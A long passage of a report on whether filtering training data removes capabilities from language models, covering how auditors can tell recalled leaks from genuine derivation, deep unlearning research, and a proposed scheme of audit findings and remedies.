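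Their theory concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more she hasn't seen. Similarly, a high share of one-off facts indicates that the data doesn't cover everything about its subject. A model whose confidence matches the data then gives some probability to statements it has never seen, and any discoveries must be among those statements.

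Write $\mu$ for the share of one-off facts. Some unseen statements are plausible given the data, and each of them is true with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let $\rho$ be the share of the model's new statements that aren't even plausible. Leaving out error terms, the probability $D$ that the model produces a discovery satisfies

$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,\mu \;\le\; D \;\le\; \beta\mu$$

Suppose that 20% of the facts are one-offs, plausible statements are true 30% to 50% of the time, and half of the model's new statements are implausible. Discoveries would then make up between 3% and 10% of what the model produces. At least half of its plausible new statements would be false, so the model would be of little use to someone who can't check them.

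To test the theory, the team built training sets of equal size and varied the share of one-off combinations of chemical elements from none to all. Both models found more new materials as that share rose. Letting the 20-billion-parameter model reason for longer raised its success rate throughout, but training on a higher share of one-off combinations still gave an advantage. Fine-tuning that model only on a genetics task left it far worse at finding materials, so the ability did not simply carry over from one science to another.

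This favours broad filters. If derivation in a field depends on varied examples from that field, removing the neighbouring examples should weaken it, and extra reasoning won't fully make up for the loss. But the bound doesn't apply to every kind of derivation. Uzunoglu and colleagues adopt a distinction between arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. They think most scientific discoveries fall in between. The string-search algorithm is close to the systematic end. A model that has learned how borders work can derive it whether its training text contained one example or a thousand, and the proofs of 2026 show how far such reasoning now goes.

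### Choosing the axioms

Some researchers argue that models can't make certain discoveries however well they reason. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. Deduction works out what follows from given rules, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack the kind of abduction that produced general relativity.

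Zahavy believes that Einstein found his starting points by imagining what a falling person would feel, which a system that has only read text can't do. He argues that they could not have come from data or deduction. Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity acts on all bodies alike, and the only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Deduction couldn't have produced the starting points either, because it has to begin from axioms. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does in diagnosing a patient, but he thinks they can't invent a cause that no existing text suggests.

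Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, answer that Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in 1900 without imagining any bodily experience. They still think models lack abduction, because a wrong belief has no physical consequences for a model and so never forces it to change its rules. Their use of Planck is historically doubtful because it understates how much he relied on induction. In October 1900 he found his formula by fitting new measurements of heat radiation, and only then looked for assumptions that would explain it, whereas they write that he had no data pointing to quantisation.

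They also describe a more damaging reply to Zahavy. Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. Einstein couldn't have taken that route in 1915 because quantum field theory did not exist, but a filtered model could. Its training text contains everything people have learned since a discovery, apart from what the filter removed, and that may include an easier route to the discovery than the one the discoverer used.

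Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. For filtering, this concession matters more than his main claim, because few answers that a developer would want to remove depend on new axioms of physics. Most are methods and results within established science, whose axioms are in textbooks. Even if Zahavy is right, the limit he describes would stop a model from deriving a fundamental theory but not the string-search algorithm.

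### Facts that someone has to measure

The most obvious limit on derivation is that principles don't determine every fact. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026) contrasts physics with the Riemann hypothesis, which a valid proof would settle. A physical theory can be consistent and elegant and still describe a different universe. General relativity predicted that the sun bends starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives, but astronomers had to observe an eclipse in 1919 to test this.

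The same holds even more strongly for the apple-storage trial, because no theory of apples predicts how long each variety keeps. The protection a filter gives by removing such results depends on what else remains in the training text. If the text still has the sugar content, skin thickness and harvest date of all twenty varieties, a good model can estimate which one keeps best, much as the materials models proposed formulas based on related ones. That estimate may be poor, though still better than a guess.

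Agents can also take measurements. The News International reports that Logan Wright's group at Yale lets Claude control laser pulses aimed at rubidium atoms and collect the data, and that a night of this can replace a week of human work. A model with a laboratory could repeat a trial whose results were removed from its training data. But whoever has to supply the laboratory bears a burden that the filter imposed and that reasoning can't reduce.

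Much hands-on skill, by contrast, was never in the training text. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. A filtered model can't derive such skill from principles, and an unfiltered model can't recall it if nobody wrote it down. The lack of this know-how makes both models less useful by about the same amount, so an auditor should give the filter no credit for it.

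### Why the trend with scale may reverse

In the studies so far, filters had more effect on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. O'Brien expects strict filtering to stop working eventually. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering.

The two expectations are compatible, because researchers measure a filter's effect as a gap between the filtered model and its matched model. Here is an invented example, with the share of questions on a removed subject that each model answers correctly:

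| Model size | Matched model | Filtered model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Medium | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Large | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Very large | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

A small model learns little about the subject even from unfiltered text, so the filter makes little difference. As models grow, the matched unfiltered model learns more of the material, while the filtered model lacks that material and can't yet derive the answers, so the gap between their scores widens. Eventually the matched model knows nearly everything on the test and can't improve much. The gap closes again if, by then, the filtered model can derive most of the answers or has learned them from the few documents the filter missed.

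Published experiments have covered only the early part of this path. The largest models had a few billion parameters, and the tests gave models little opportunity to derive answers. Most tests measured how well a model predicted text or answered short questions, and the protein models don't reason in words at all. A widening gap under those conditions is no evidence against a later reversal.

The reversal should come early for answers that follow from principles, such as the string-search algorithm, but it may never come for measured facts, such as the results of the apple trial.

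## How surely an auditor can tell recall from derivation

A strong model may derive an answer that was removed from its training data. An auditor who gets that answer therefore has to estimate how likely the model would be to give it if the filter had leaked and if it hadn't, then decide whether they are certain enough to act.

### How much one correct answer shows

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a description of the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm got past a filter. The auditor asks the filtered model what determines how far the pattern slides after a mismatch, and allows it no reasoning. The model answers at once that it is the longest border of the matched text. The auditor estimates that a model would do this 80% of the time if there was a leak and 10% of the time if there wasn't. The probability of a leak is now

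$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.24}{0.31} \approx 0.77$$

The result depends heavily on the 10%. If the model is good enough at unwritten reasoning to get the answer 40% of the time without a leak, the same observation raises the probability of a leak only to 46%. As models improve, an immediate correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a leak.

### Whether 77% is enough

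If an auditor mistakes a leak for a derivation, the developer leaves a fixable fault in the filter, which will probably miss the same page when it screens data for the next training run. The opposite mistake leads the developer to retrain the model at great expense, only for the new model to derive the answer again.

Suppose that retraining costs *R* and that removing a real leak would prevent a loss of *L*. With a probability *p* of a leak, retraining is worth its cost if

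$$pL > R$$

If retraining costs $1 million and a leak would cost $4 million, the developer should retrain whenever *p* is above 25%, so 77% is more than enough. If retraining costs $9 million and the leak would cost $10 million, *p* has to be above 90%, so the auditor needs more evidence. Searching the training data is much cheaper than retraining, so a fairly weak suspicion can justify a search.

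### A matched model under three conditions

The best way to estimate figures like the 80% and the 10% is to compare the filtered model with its matched model. The auditor asks both models the same question many times, with search tools switched off, under three conditions: answering at once, answering after reasoning, and answering with the premises in the prompt.

*Memory Dial* (2026) argues for such comparisons in general, because studying a finished model can't separate memorization from other differences between models, such as architecture and training data. The experiments in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) follow the same principle by comparing pairs of models with the same architecture and training budget, where one model in each pair learned from text with the named entities disguised.

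The question should have a short answer, because a model asked for a whole search program can work out the method while it writes the code, even with reasoning switched off. For string search, the premises in the prompt could explain what borders are and how to list them, but they shouldn't mention their use in searching.

The table shows invented success rates for a matched model and four possible filtered models.

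| Model | At once | After reasoning | With premises | Likely explanation | Also possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 85% | 92% | 96% | Recall | Derivation as well |
| Filtered A | 80% | 90% | 95% | Recall of a leak | Silent inference, or an easy guess |
| Filtered B | 3% | 60% | 90% | Derivation | Recall that needs reasoning to surface |
| Filtered C | 3% | 5% | 85% | Missing premises | Premises that the model knows but doesn't connect |
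| Filtered D | 3% | 5% | 8% | Inability to use the premises | Trained reluctance, or a badly written prompt |

The comparison is less useful if the matched model, which was trained on the removed text, also can't answer immediately. In that case, training on the text doesn't produce an immediate answer, so a filtered model's failure to give one is weak evidence that no text leaked through the filter.

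The matched model's 85% also overstates the effect of a leak, because that model's training text may contain thousands of descriptions of the algorithm, while a leak may consist of one or two.

To estimate how often a model succeeds without a leak, the auditor can use new questions of similar difficulty, written after the model's training ended. Dropping the new questions the model gets right, in case their answers were in the training data after all, would make the auditor's 10% too low, and too many derivations would then look like leaks. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' answers to their training data, warns that this kind of screening leaves a sample biased towards questions that models fail.

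### Stored answers that need reasoning to surface

Models often need to reason before they can recall a fact, so Model B's results could be recall even though they look like derivation. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and had it finish the sentence or answer a question without reasoning. They then removed the passage and asked about the fact, both with and without reasoning.

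The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they seemed not to have stored. These were simple facts, such as where a band played its first concert, so there was little to derive.

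Reasoning helped most with recalling rare facts. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85% of the facts it had stored from the most popular pages but only 63% of those from the least popular. Text that gets past the filter is usually rare too, because the filter has removed most other copies, so the model may well recall a leaked answer only after reasoning.

To study why reasoning helps, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of simple factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when reasoning was switched off. The extra computation helped even though the text had no useful content.

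Related facts helped more. The model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal at once, but it could when the prompt listed the first nine. This is a problem for the condition in which the auditor supplies the premises, because a premise can help the model recall the answer as well as derive it.

One way to separate the two effects is to also test a prompt with facts that are related to the answer but don't imply it. For the string-search algorithm, these could be the year of publication and what else its inventors worked on. If such facts help the filtered model as much as an explanation of borders does, the model is probably recalling the algorithm. If only the explanation helps, it is more likely deriving it.

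The type of answer matters too. If a model reasons for a while and then names the apple variety that kept best in a trial removed from the training data, and the remaining text gives little basis for an estimate, it has probably recalled the result. For the string-search algorithm, reasoning followed by the right answer fits derivation much better.

### Immediate answers without a leak

Model A's results look like recall, but models can also infer an answer without writing anything down. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, gave models of up to 32 billion parameters school mathematics problems in 11 languages and made them answer immediately. In languages such as English and Chinese, the largest model got about 20% right on the first attempt. On competition problems, this ability largely disappeared. The strongest models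 of late 2026 can do much longer calculations silently, so an auditor can't safely assume they have the same limit.

A chess experiment shows how close a model can come to its matched model without any leak. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models only on games in which no king was ever in check. They then gave the models positions from other games in which a king had just come into check for the first time. The models' top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all kinds of games.

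Ordinary games had taught the models most of what they needed to choose between legal replies, so an auditor who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that games with checks had slipped through the filter. The models were worse at identifying which replies were legal, but a test that ranks only legal moves doesn't measure this.

Fast relearning can similarly mislead an auditor. In another version of the experiment, the games still included replies to check, but the models were not trained to predict them. When that training resumed, the most advanced of these models needed less than 1% of the data that a new model would need to reach the same level, or 3% to 7.5% including a short warm-up. Fast relearning on its own is not proof of a leak, because a model can relearn a skill quickly if it has learned closely related ones.

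### Searching the training data

If the auditor can search the training text, the obvious next step is to look for the answer and paraphrases of it. For a string-search algorithm, this includes other names for the border table, such as "failure function" and "prefix function", and code with the same structure but different variable names. A language model can read the most promising results and pick out those that describe the same idea in other words.

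A search that finds nothing is only as convincing as its ability to find things. The auditor can measure this by hiding known paraphrases in a copy of the data and counting how many the search finds. Suppose it finds 60% of them. If a search of the real data then finds nothing, the probability of a leak in the earlier example falls from 77% to 58%:

$$\frac{0.24 \times 0.40}{0.24 \times 0.40 + 0.07 \times 1} \approx 0.58$$

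This assumes that a leak's visibility to the search doesn't affect whether the model can recall it at once.

Finding the answer on a page of the training data doesn't prove that the model learned it there. The direct test is to retrain the model without that page and see whether it still gives the answer. This takes a lot of computing even on a small scale. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, checked 50 passages this way and had to train a separate small model for each.

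They also propose a test that takes less compute than retraining. It compares how likely the model is to produce the end of a passage after its real beginning and after random pieces of training text. If the ending is likely either way, it is common, as the name "John Doe" is in many sentences. In the largest models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that older methods had labelled memorized were common in this sense. The test agreed fairly well with retraining, with a correlation of 0.71, but it works only on exact wording, so it wouldn't identify recall in paraphrase.

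*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents affected the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 80 questions. For factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For simple mathematics questions, the answer almost never appeared in those documents, even when it was somewhere in the sample. The influential documents often showed how to solve that type of problem, and the same documents tended to affect answers to other problems of the type.

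This was good early evidence that models can apply a method they have learned instead of recalling a result. The approach is harder to use in an audit, because ranking all of the training data for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues therefore ranked only a sample, which would usually miss a single leaked page.

### Changing the question

The auditor can also change the question so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. Liu and colleagues took problems that a model had solved without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, then changed one number in each. In English, the models still gave the old answer to 27–32% of the changed problems when they answered without reasoning, and to 16–25% when they could reason. These figures overstate memorization because the change left the correct answer the same in about 10% of the problems.

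When the English problems were reworded without changing the answer, the largest model got 81% right when it answered immediately and 99% with reasoning, so it wasn't relying only on the original wording.

A particularly good variation on string search allows the pattern to contain a question mark that matches any character. The usual table of slides no longer works, because the question mark can match one letter in the pattern and a different one in the text. If a program treats the question mark as equal to every letter when it builds the table, it will report a false match for the pattern a?b in the text accb. A model that reproduces the standard algorithm with this small change will make that mistake, while one that has worked out why the algorithm is correct is more likely to avoid it.

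Falling into the trap doesn't prove that a model recalled the algorithm, since people who derive a method also overlook exceptions. Avoiding the trap doesn't prove derivation either, because the model may have learned the algorithm from a leak and then thought carefully about the new case. The matched model helps here too, because its results show how often a model that certainly had the removed text makes the mistake.

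The altered question should also be about as hard as the original. When Li and colleagues rewrote school mathematics problems with longer numbers, decimals or binary, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. Memorization may explain part of that drop, but binary arithmetic is also harder for a model trained on little of it.

Pairs of questions reduce this problem. Marosi and Antal built pairs of chess positions with the same two candidate moves, where each move was legal on only one of the boards. A model that ignored the board would prefer the same move both times and score zero. The filtered models, which had never trained on games with checks, preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93% to 97% for the fully trained models. The filtered models therefore did take the position into account, but they performed much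 worse than the fully trained models, a difference that was barely visible in the ranking test.

Examining a model's internal activity does not yet give auditors an easier way to tell recall from derivation. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found a signal in a very small model's internal activity that separated mathematics problems from trivia questions with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier that used only the words of the questions reached 96%, and the signal changed considerably after further training. The signal also identifies the type of question, which doesn't establish how the model reached a particular answer.

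### Leaks in models trained on old text

An auditor could easily mistake a leak for a discovery in a model trained only on old text. Developers filter such a model's training data by date, so any knowledge it has of later events that nobody could have predicted must come from a leak.

Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025 for TypewriterLM, whose training text was meant to end in 1913. They dropped events whose descriptions gave away the year and events that a modern model couldn't date correctly, which left 1,744. The table shows how often four models gave correct information about an event beyond what was in the question.

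| Model | Text ends | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM has the best score for leaks, but it could also recall almost nothing about events before its cutoff. Its training data might have included plenty of later text that it can't recall. A leak test is informative only if the model can recall material that was certainly in its training data. Even TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the earlier events, so its low leak rate is weak evidence that its training data was free of later text.

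Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks to misdated publications. Library catalogues often list a journal or an annual report under the year it began. The fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 probably leaked into TypewriterLM from a series of reports on American mineral resources that began in 1882. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably leaked into an earlier version from a parliamentary journal that began in 1789. The researchers never found the source of a third leak, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

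If a model gives the date of the Civil Rights Act, an auditor can tell that it didn't derive it. A leaked physics paper would be much harder to recognise. The journal *Nature* began in 1869, so its 1919 reports on the eclipse that supported general relativity could enter a training set dated 1869. If a model trained on that set described how gravity bends light, it might seem to have passed the Einstein test even if it was only recalling those reports.

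*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a similar problem. The developers used a classifier to remove documents that mentioned things from after 1930, but Talkie's answers still included Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president. But Talkie also named the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which nobody could have guessed, and dated it to 1935 instead of 1933. The model had recalled a leaked text inaccurately, but an auditor might take the wrong date as a sign that it had derived the answer.

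Auditors can look for arbitrary details of this kind in other subjects. A model might derive the string-search algorithm, but it can't derive the names of its inventors. If it gives both, it has probably seen some text about the algorithm, although the names could have come from a page that didn't explain it.

Developers can plant such details, as the telephone company in *Feist v. Rural* did when it put invented entries in its directory. Four of them turned up in its competitor's directory. A developer could add a few documents with invented details about the target to the training data before filtering. If the finished model reproduces those details, the documents got through the filter. A model's failure to reproduce them is evidence only about documents like the planted ones.

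### What outside auditors cannot do

Most of these checks require the training data or a matched model, and outside auditors usually have neither. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In 2025, Li and colleagues knew of only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, whose training data was fully open and indexed for search.

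An auditor needs the training data to find a leaked page or measure how thorough a search was, and a matched model to tell whether the filter made any difference. Without the matched model, the auditor has to guess the two probabilities the verdict depends on. The auditor can still question the filtered model under the three conditions, vary the questions and look for arbitrary details. A detail that nobody could derive may be strong evidence of a leak, but none of these tests can rule out a leak.

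An auditor of a pretraining filter needs the pretraining text, including the documents that the filter removed. Broader access may not include that text. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for signs of scheming, describes a level of access at which evaluators inspect the inputs to training, but its examples are all from stages after pretraining.

Developers that won't share this text could run searches the auditor wrote and return the matches. The auditor would have to trust that the developer searched all the data, but could test the search with hidden paraphrases. A developer could also train a small matched pair, although small models may derive much less than the model under audit.

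With an open-weight model, an auditor can fine-tune a copy on a few descriptions of the removed answer and see what recall looks like. This gives a rough estimate of how the model would behave after a leak. But fine-tuning comes at the end of training, so the model may remember a text better than if it had seen it early in pretraining. Tiwari and colleagues also caution that substitutes for a properly retrained model that use less compute are hard to make accurate.

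## Which points on the range count as failure

The table shows which of the five points on the range from recall to derivation count as failure under each view. The answer is the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, the filter is meant to remove every description and implementation of it, and the matched model recalls it easily.

| How the model got the answer | Provenance view | Outcome view | Cost view | Agreement |
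|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Failed | Failed | Failed, because the answer costs about the same as from the matched model | Yes |
| Recall in paraphrase | Failed | Failed | Failed, for the same reason | Yes |
| Recalled premises | Worked, if the premises were outside the target | Failed | Mostly failed, because one short inference adds little cost | No |
| Analogy from the Aho-Corasick method | Worked, if that method was outside the target | Failed | Depends on how readily the model finds the analogy | No |
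| Derivation from general principles | Worked | Failed | Worked for as long as the derivation stays expensive | No |

The rows for recalled premises and analogy are the hardest to judge. On the provenance view, whether they count as failures depends on whether the filter was meant to remove the premises. A developer who wants the model to stop giving the answer has to decide whether the filter should target them too, which is difficult because removing a statement doesn't remove the other statements that imply it.

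### What follows from the facts that remain

Logicians studied this problem long before language models existed, under the name contraction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, contracting a set of beliefs by a statement should leave a set that no longer implies the statement, without giving up any belief unnecessarily. Database designers faced a practical version of the problem when users with low security clearance could infer secret entries from ordinary ones. Stickel (1994), in *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading*, blocked such inferences by raising the classification of some ordinary entries, and searched for the set of upgrades with the lowest total penalty.

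Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models. Let $K$ be the facts a model holds and $R$ a set of rules for inferring new facts from old ones. The deductive closure, $\Omega(K,R)$, contains the facts in $K$ and everything that anyone can infer from them by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. If a developer removes a set of facts $U$, the target fact $k$ is deeply unlearned when

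$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

For unlearning to be more than superficial, nobody must be able to infer the target from the facts that remain. If the target is gone but still follows from those facts, the unlearning is only superficial.

Here is a slightly extended version of their example. The target is the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, and the model also holds four other facts:

1. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
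2. Camila's husband is Xavier.
3. Willa's mother is Camila.
4. Wyatt's sister is Willa.

Suppose the rules are that a husband's children are also his wife's, and that sisters and brothers have the same mother. If only the target is removed, it still follows from facts 1 and 2, and also from facts 3 and 4. Removing fact 1 as well still leaves facts 3 and 4. Blocking both derivations requires removing at least two facts besides the target, one from each pair, and there are four ways to choose them.

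If we add a fifth fact, that Willa's father is Xavier, and the rule that siblings have the same father, removing facts 1 and 3 is no longer enough, because facts 4 and 5 imply fact 1, and facts 1 and 2 imply the target. The developer could instead remove facts 1 and 4, or fact 2 and either 3 or 4.

The same thing can happen with recalled premises. If a developer removes the statement that the longest border determines how far the pattern slides, a model can still infer it from more basic facts about borders.

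With five facts, anyone can check every combination by hand. In general, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) proves the problem is NP-hard even for a fixed set of simple rules without negation or loops. An auditor can therefore reasonably ask a developer for a good set of facts to remove, but not for proof that no smaller set would work.

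### Tests of deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They taught the facts to four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, then used four unlearning methods to try to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. After each attempt, they measured the share of a minimal removal set that the model had lost and the share of the other facts it had kept.

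No method reached 80% on both measures, even though each attempt had only one target. Removing the target alone was easy, and the best method did little other damage. Removing it deeply could mean removing more than ten facts, and the models lost many unrelated facts in the process. Most of the damage was to other family relationships, while biographical facts such as birth years survived better.

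These were small models with made-up facts and strict rules, and real inference is usually less certain. If Willa is only a half-sister, for instance, she and Wyatt may have different mothers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore used real facts and had a stronger language model rate how confidently it could infer each target from what the unlearned model still held. One unlearned fact was that the firm B+H Architects had designed Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still held that the firm was known for its work with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned the building. Those two facts make B+H a good guess for the designer, though they don't prove it.

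Counting such related facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases, and by more than 30% in over half. Facts the models held with low confidence also helped the stronger model infer the targets. So a developer can't assume a premise is harmless just because the filtered model shows low confidence in it.

Three papers from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *ShadowBench*, unlearning suppressed one reasoning model's direct recall, but the model still correctly answered 58% to 69% of questions about associated facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* reports that multi-step questions sometimes recover a removed fact more easily than direct ones. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* sets a suitably strict standard, under which a fact counts as forgotten only if no direct, reversed or indirect question reveals it. For example, a model that has forgotten how long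 the space shuttle Challenger flew before it broke apart should also fail when the question refers only to "the disaster of January 1986".

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to do better by deliberately removing supporting facts. They targeted 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. They searched each model for chains of facts that supported a target, then looked for a way to break every chain while removing as little as possible. This is quick to compute when the inferences are simple chains. The table shows results for one unlearning method on a 31-billion-parameter model.

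| What the team removed | Weakening of supporting chains, where 1 is complete | Unchanged answers about neighbouring facts | Score on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| The targets only | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| The targets and the lowest-cost set | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |

Removing every supporting fact severely damaged this model, but it still scored 74% on MMLU, so it had probably lost the ability to respond properly rather than all its knowledge. The same removal did much less damage to a 27-billion-parameter model. Removing the lowest-cost set did less harm but left many chains partly intact.

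The average weakening on the 27-billion-parameter model fell from 0.99 to 0.73 as the number of targets rose from 50 to 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search found a smaller share of the chains for the extra targets. The measure covers only chains the researchers knew about, so it may miss other ways of inferring the target.

The damage comes from adjusting a finished model's parameters, which a filter never does, so that part of the evidence doesn't apply to filters. But filters face the same logical problem, since a model trained without the documents that state an answer may still learn everything that implies it. A filter also removes whole documents or passages, so cutting one supporting fact also removes everything else in that document or passage.

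### Where a forget-closure ends

Yang's forget-closure is an attempt to list everything that would have to be removed. It includes direct statements of the result, proofs, code and paraphrases. It also includes the intermediate results that lead to the answer, longer chains of reasoning from which a model could reconstruct it, and other formulations that give the same output.

After removing all this, Yang would run a re-derivation trial. The model gets only permitted axioms and tools, and has to produce a result that something outside the model can check. For a theorem, that could be a proof that a proof checker accepts. For the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, it would be code that passes hidden tests and runs fast enough. A success counts only if further checks, including a little fine-tuning to bring out anything the model retained, find no trace of the removed material.

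The outside check is the best part of the proposal because it lets an auditor score a derivation without judging how convincing the reasoning looks. But if the closure contained everything that implies the result, it would include the permitted axioms, and no model could pass the trial. Any successful derivation shows that enough was left to imply the result. The trial therefore makes sense only if the closure is limited to material within some distance of the answer, such as everything from which a model could infer it in three steps.

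Yang's own example shows how easy it is to misplace that boundary. Yang proposes removing the algorithm and all its prerequisite explanations, then having the model derive a fast search from first principles, "e.g., reasoning about prefix functions". But "prefix function" is another name for the border table on which the algorithm is based. A model that starts from prefix functions has recalled premises, and most of the derivation is already done.

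Even a closure with a sensible boundary can include a lot of ordinary science. For string search, a closure reaching three steps back from the answer might include borders, the Aho-Corasick method and parts of automata theory, which programmers use for many other purposes. Yang accepts that closures for physics, chemistry and biology would need to be constructed carefully. Very general premises also appear in so many documents that a filter could hardly remove them all. Unlearning seems to have a similar difficulty, since *GONE* (2026) found everyday commonsense relations much harder to remove from a model than specific encyclopaedia facts.

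The filter also has to widen as models improve. Broad filters already remove useful science, so at some point a developer has to stop widening the filter and rely on something else.

### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain the limit by distinguishing observed information, which the training data states, from latent information, which a model can derive from patterns in that data. If the data says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model can infer where Carlos will be on Thursday, although no document mentions it. A developer can delete the two statements but not the inference, because the inference isn't in the data.

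Bogen and colleagues argue that even retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data, which researchers often call the "gold standard" of unlearning, can't guarantee what the model will produce. Their paper is mostly about unlearning, but this point applies directly to filters, because a pretraining filter removes the unwanted data before the model is first trained.

Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. To prevent this, the developers could also remove those photographs, and then perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice, but each step would remove more images that nobody objected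 to.

Chemistry has the same problem. Bogen and colleagues point out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. They think removing all of it would be too broad, and they add that a formula alone isn't enough to make the molecule.

They advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They want people to judge each method against a specific legal or practical aim, and to look at the whole system, including any output filters. They also suggest asking whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. Under that standard, a company that had removed the data and suppressed related outputs would not face a massive fine because some output still resembled the removed data.

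That is a fair standard for fines but a poor one for deciding whether to release a model. Reviewers need to make separate findings on whether the developer did its job and whether the model is safe enough.

### Three findings and their remedies

The rule below is this report's synthesis of the three views, and none of the cited sources proposes it. An auditor who gets a removed answer out of a model chooses one of three findings, each with a different remedy, rather than giving a single verdict of success or failure.

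| Finding | What the auditor has to show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The filter missed material within its target | Target material stayed in the training text, and the model got the answer from it | Filter again and retrain |
| The target was too narrow | The answer came from material outside the target, and removing that material would have made the answer much harder to get at an acceptable cost | Redraw the target, then filter and retrain |
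| The filter did all it could, and the safeguard is still not enough | No target with an acceptable cost would have made the answer hard enough to get | Add other safeguards or restrict release |

The first finding comes from the provenance view. The auditor uses the cost view to tell the second finding from the third, which requires estimating how much difference a wider target would make. The outcome view determines whether the developer has to act before release. If the model gives a hazardous answer too easily, the developer shouldn't release it as it is, whichever finding applies.

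The tests of deep unlearning give good reason to doubt that a developer could avoid retraining after the first finding by unlearning the leaked material. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Methods that confine a subject to one part of the network could make the next run less fragile. Shilov and colleagues cite an earlier method of this kind that still worked when the labels caught only half of the harmful examples.

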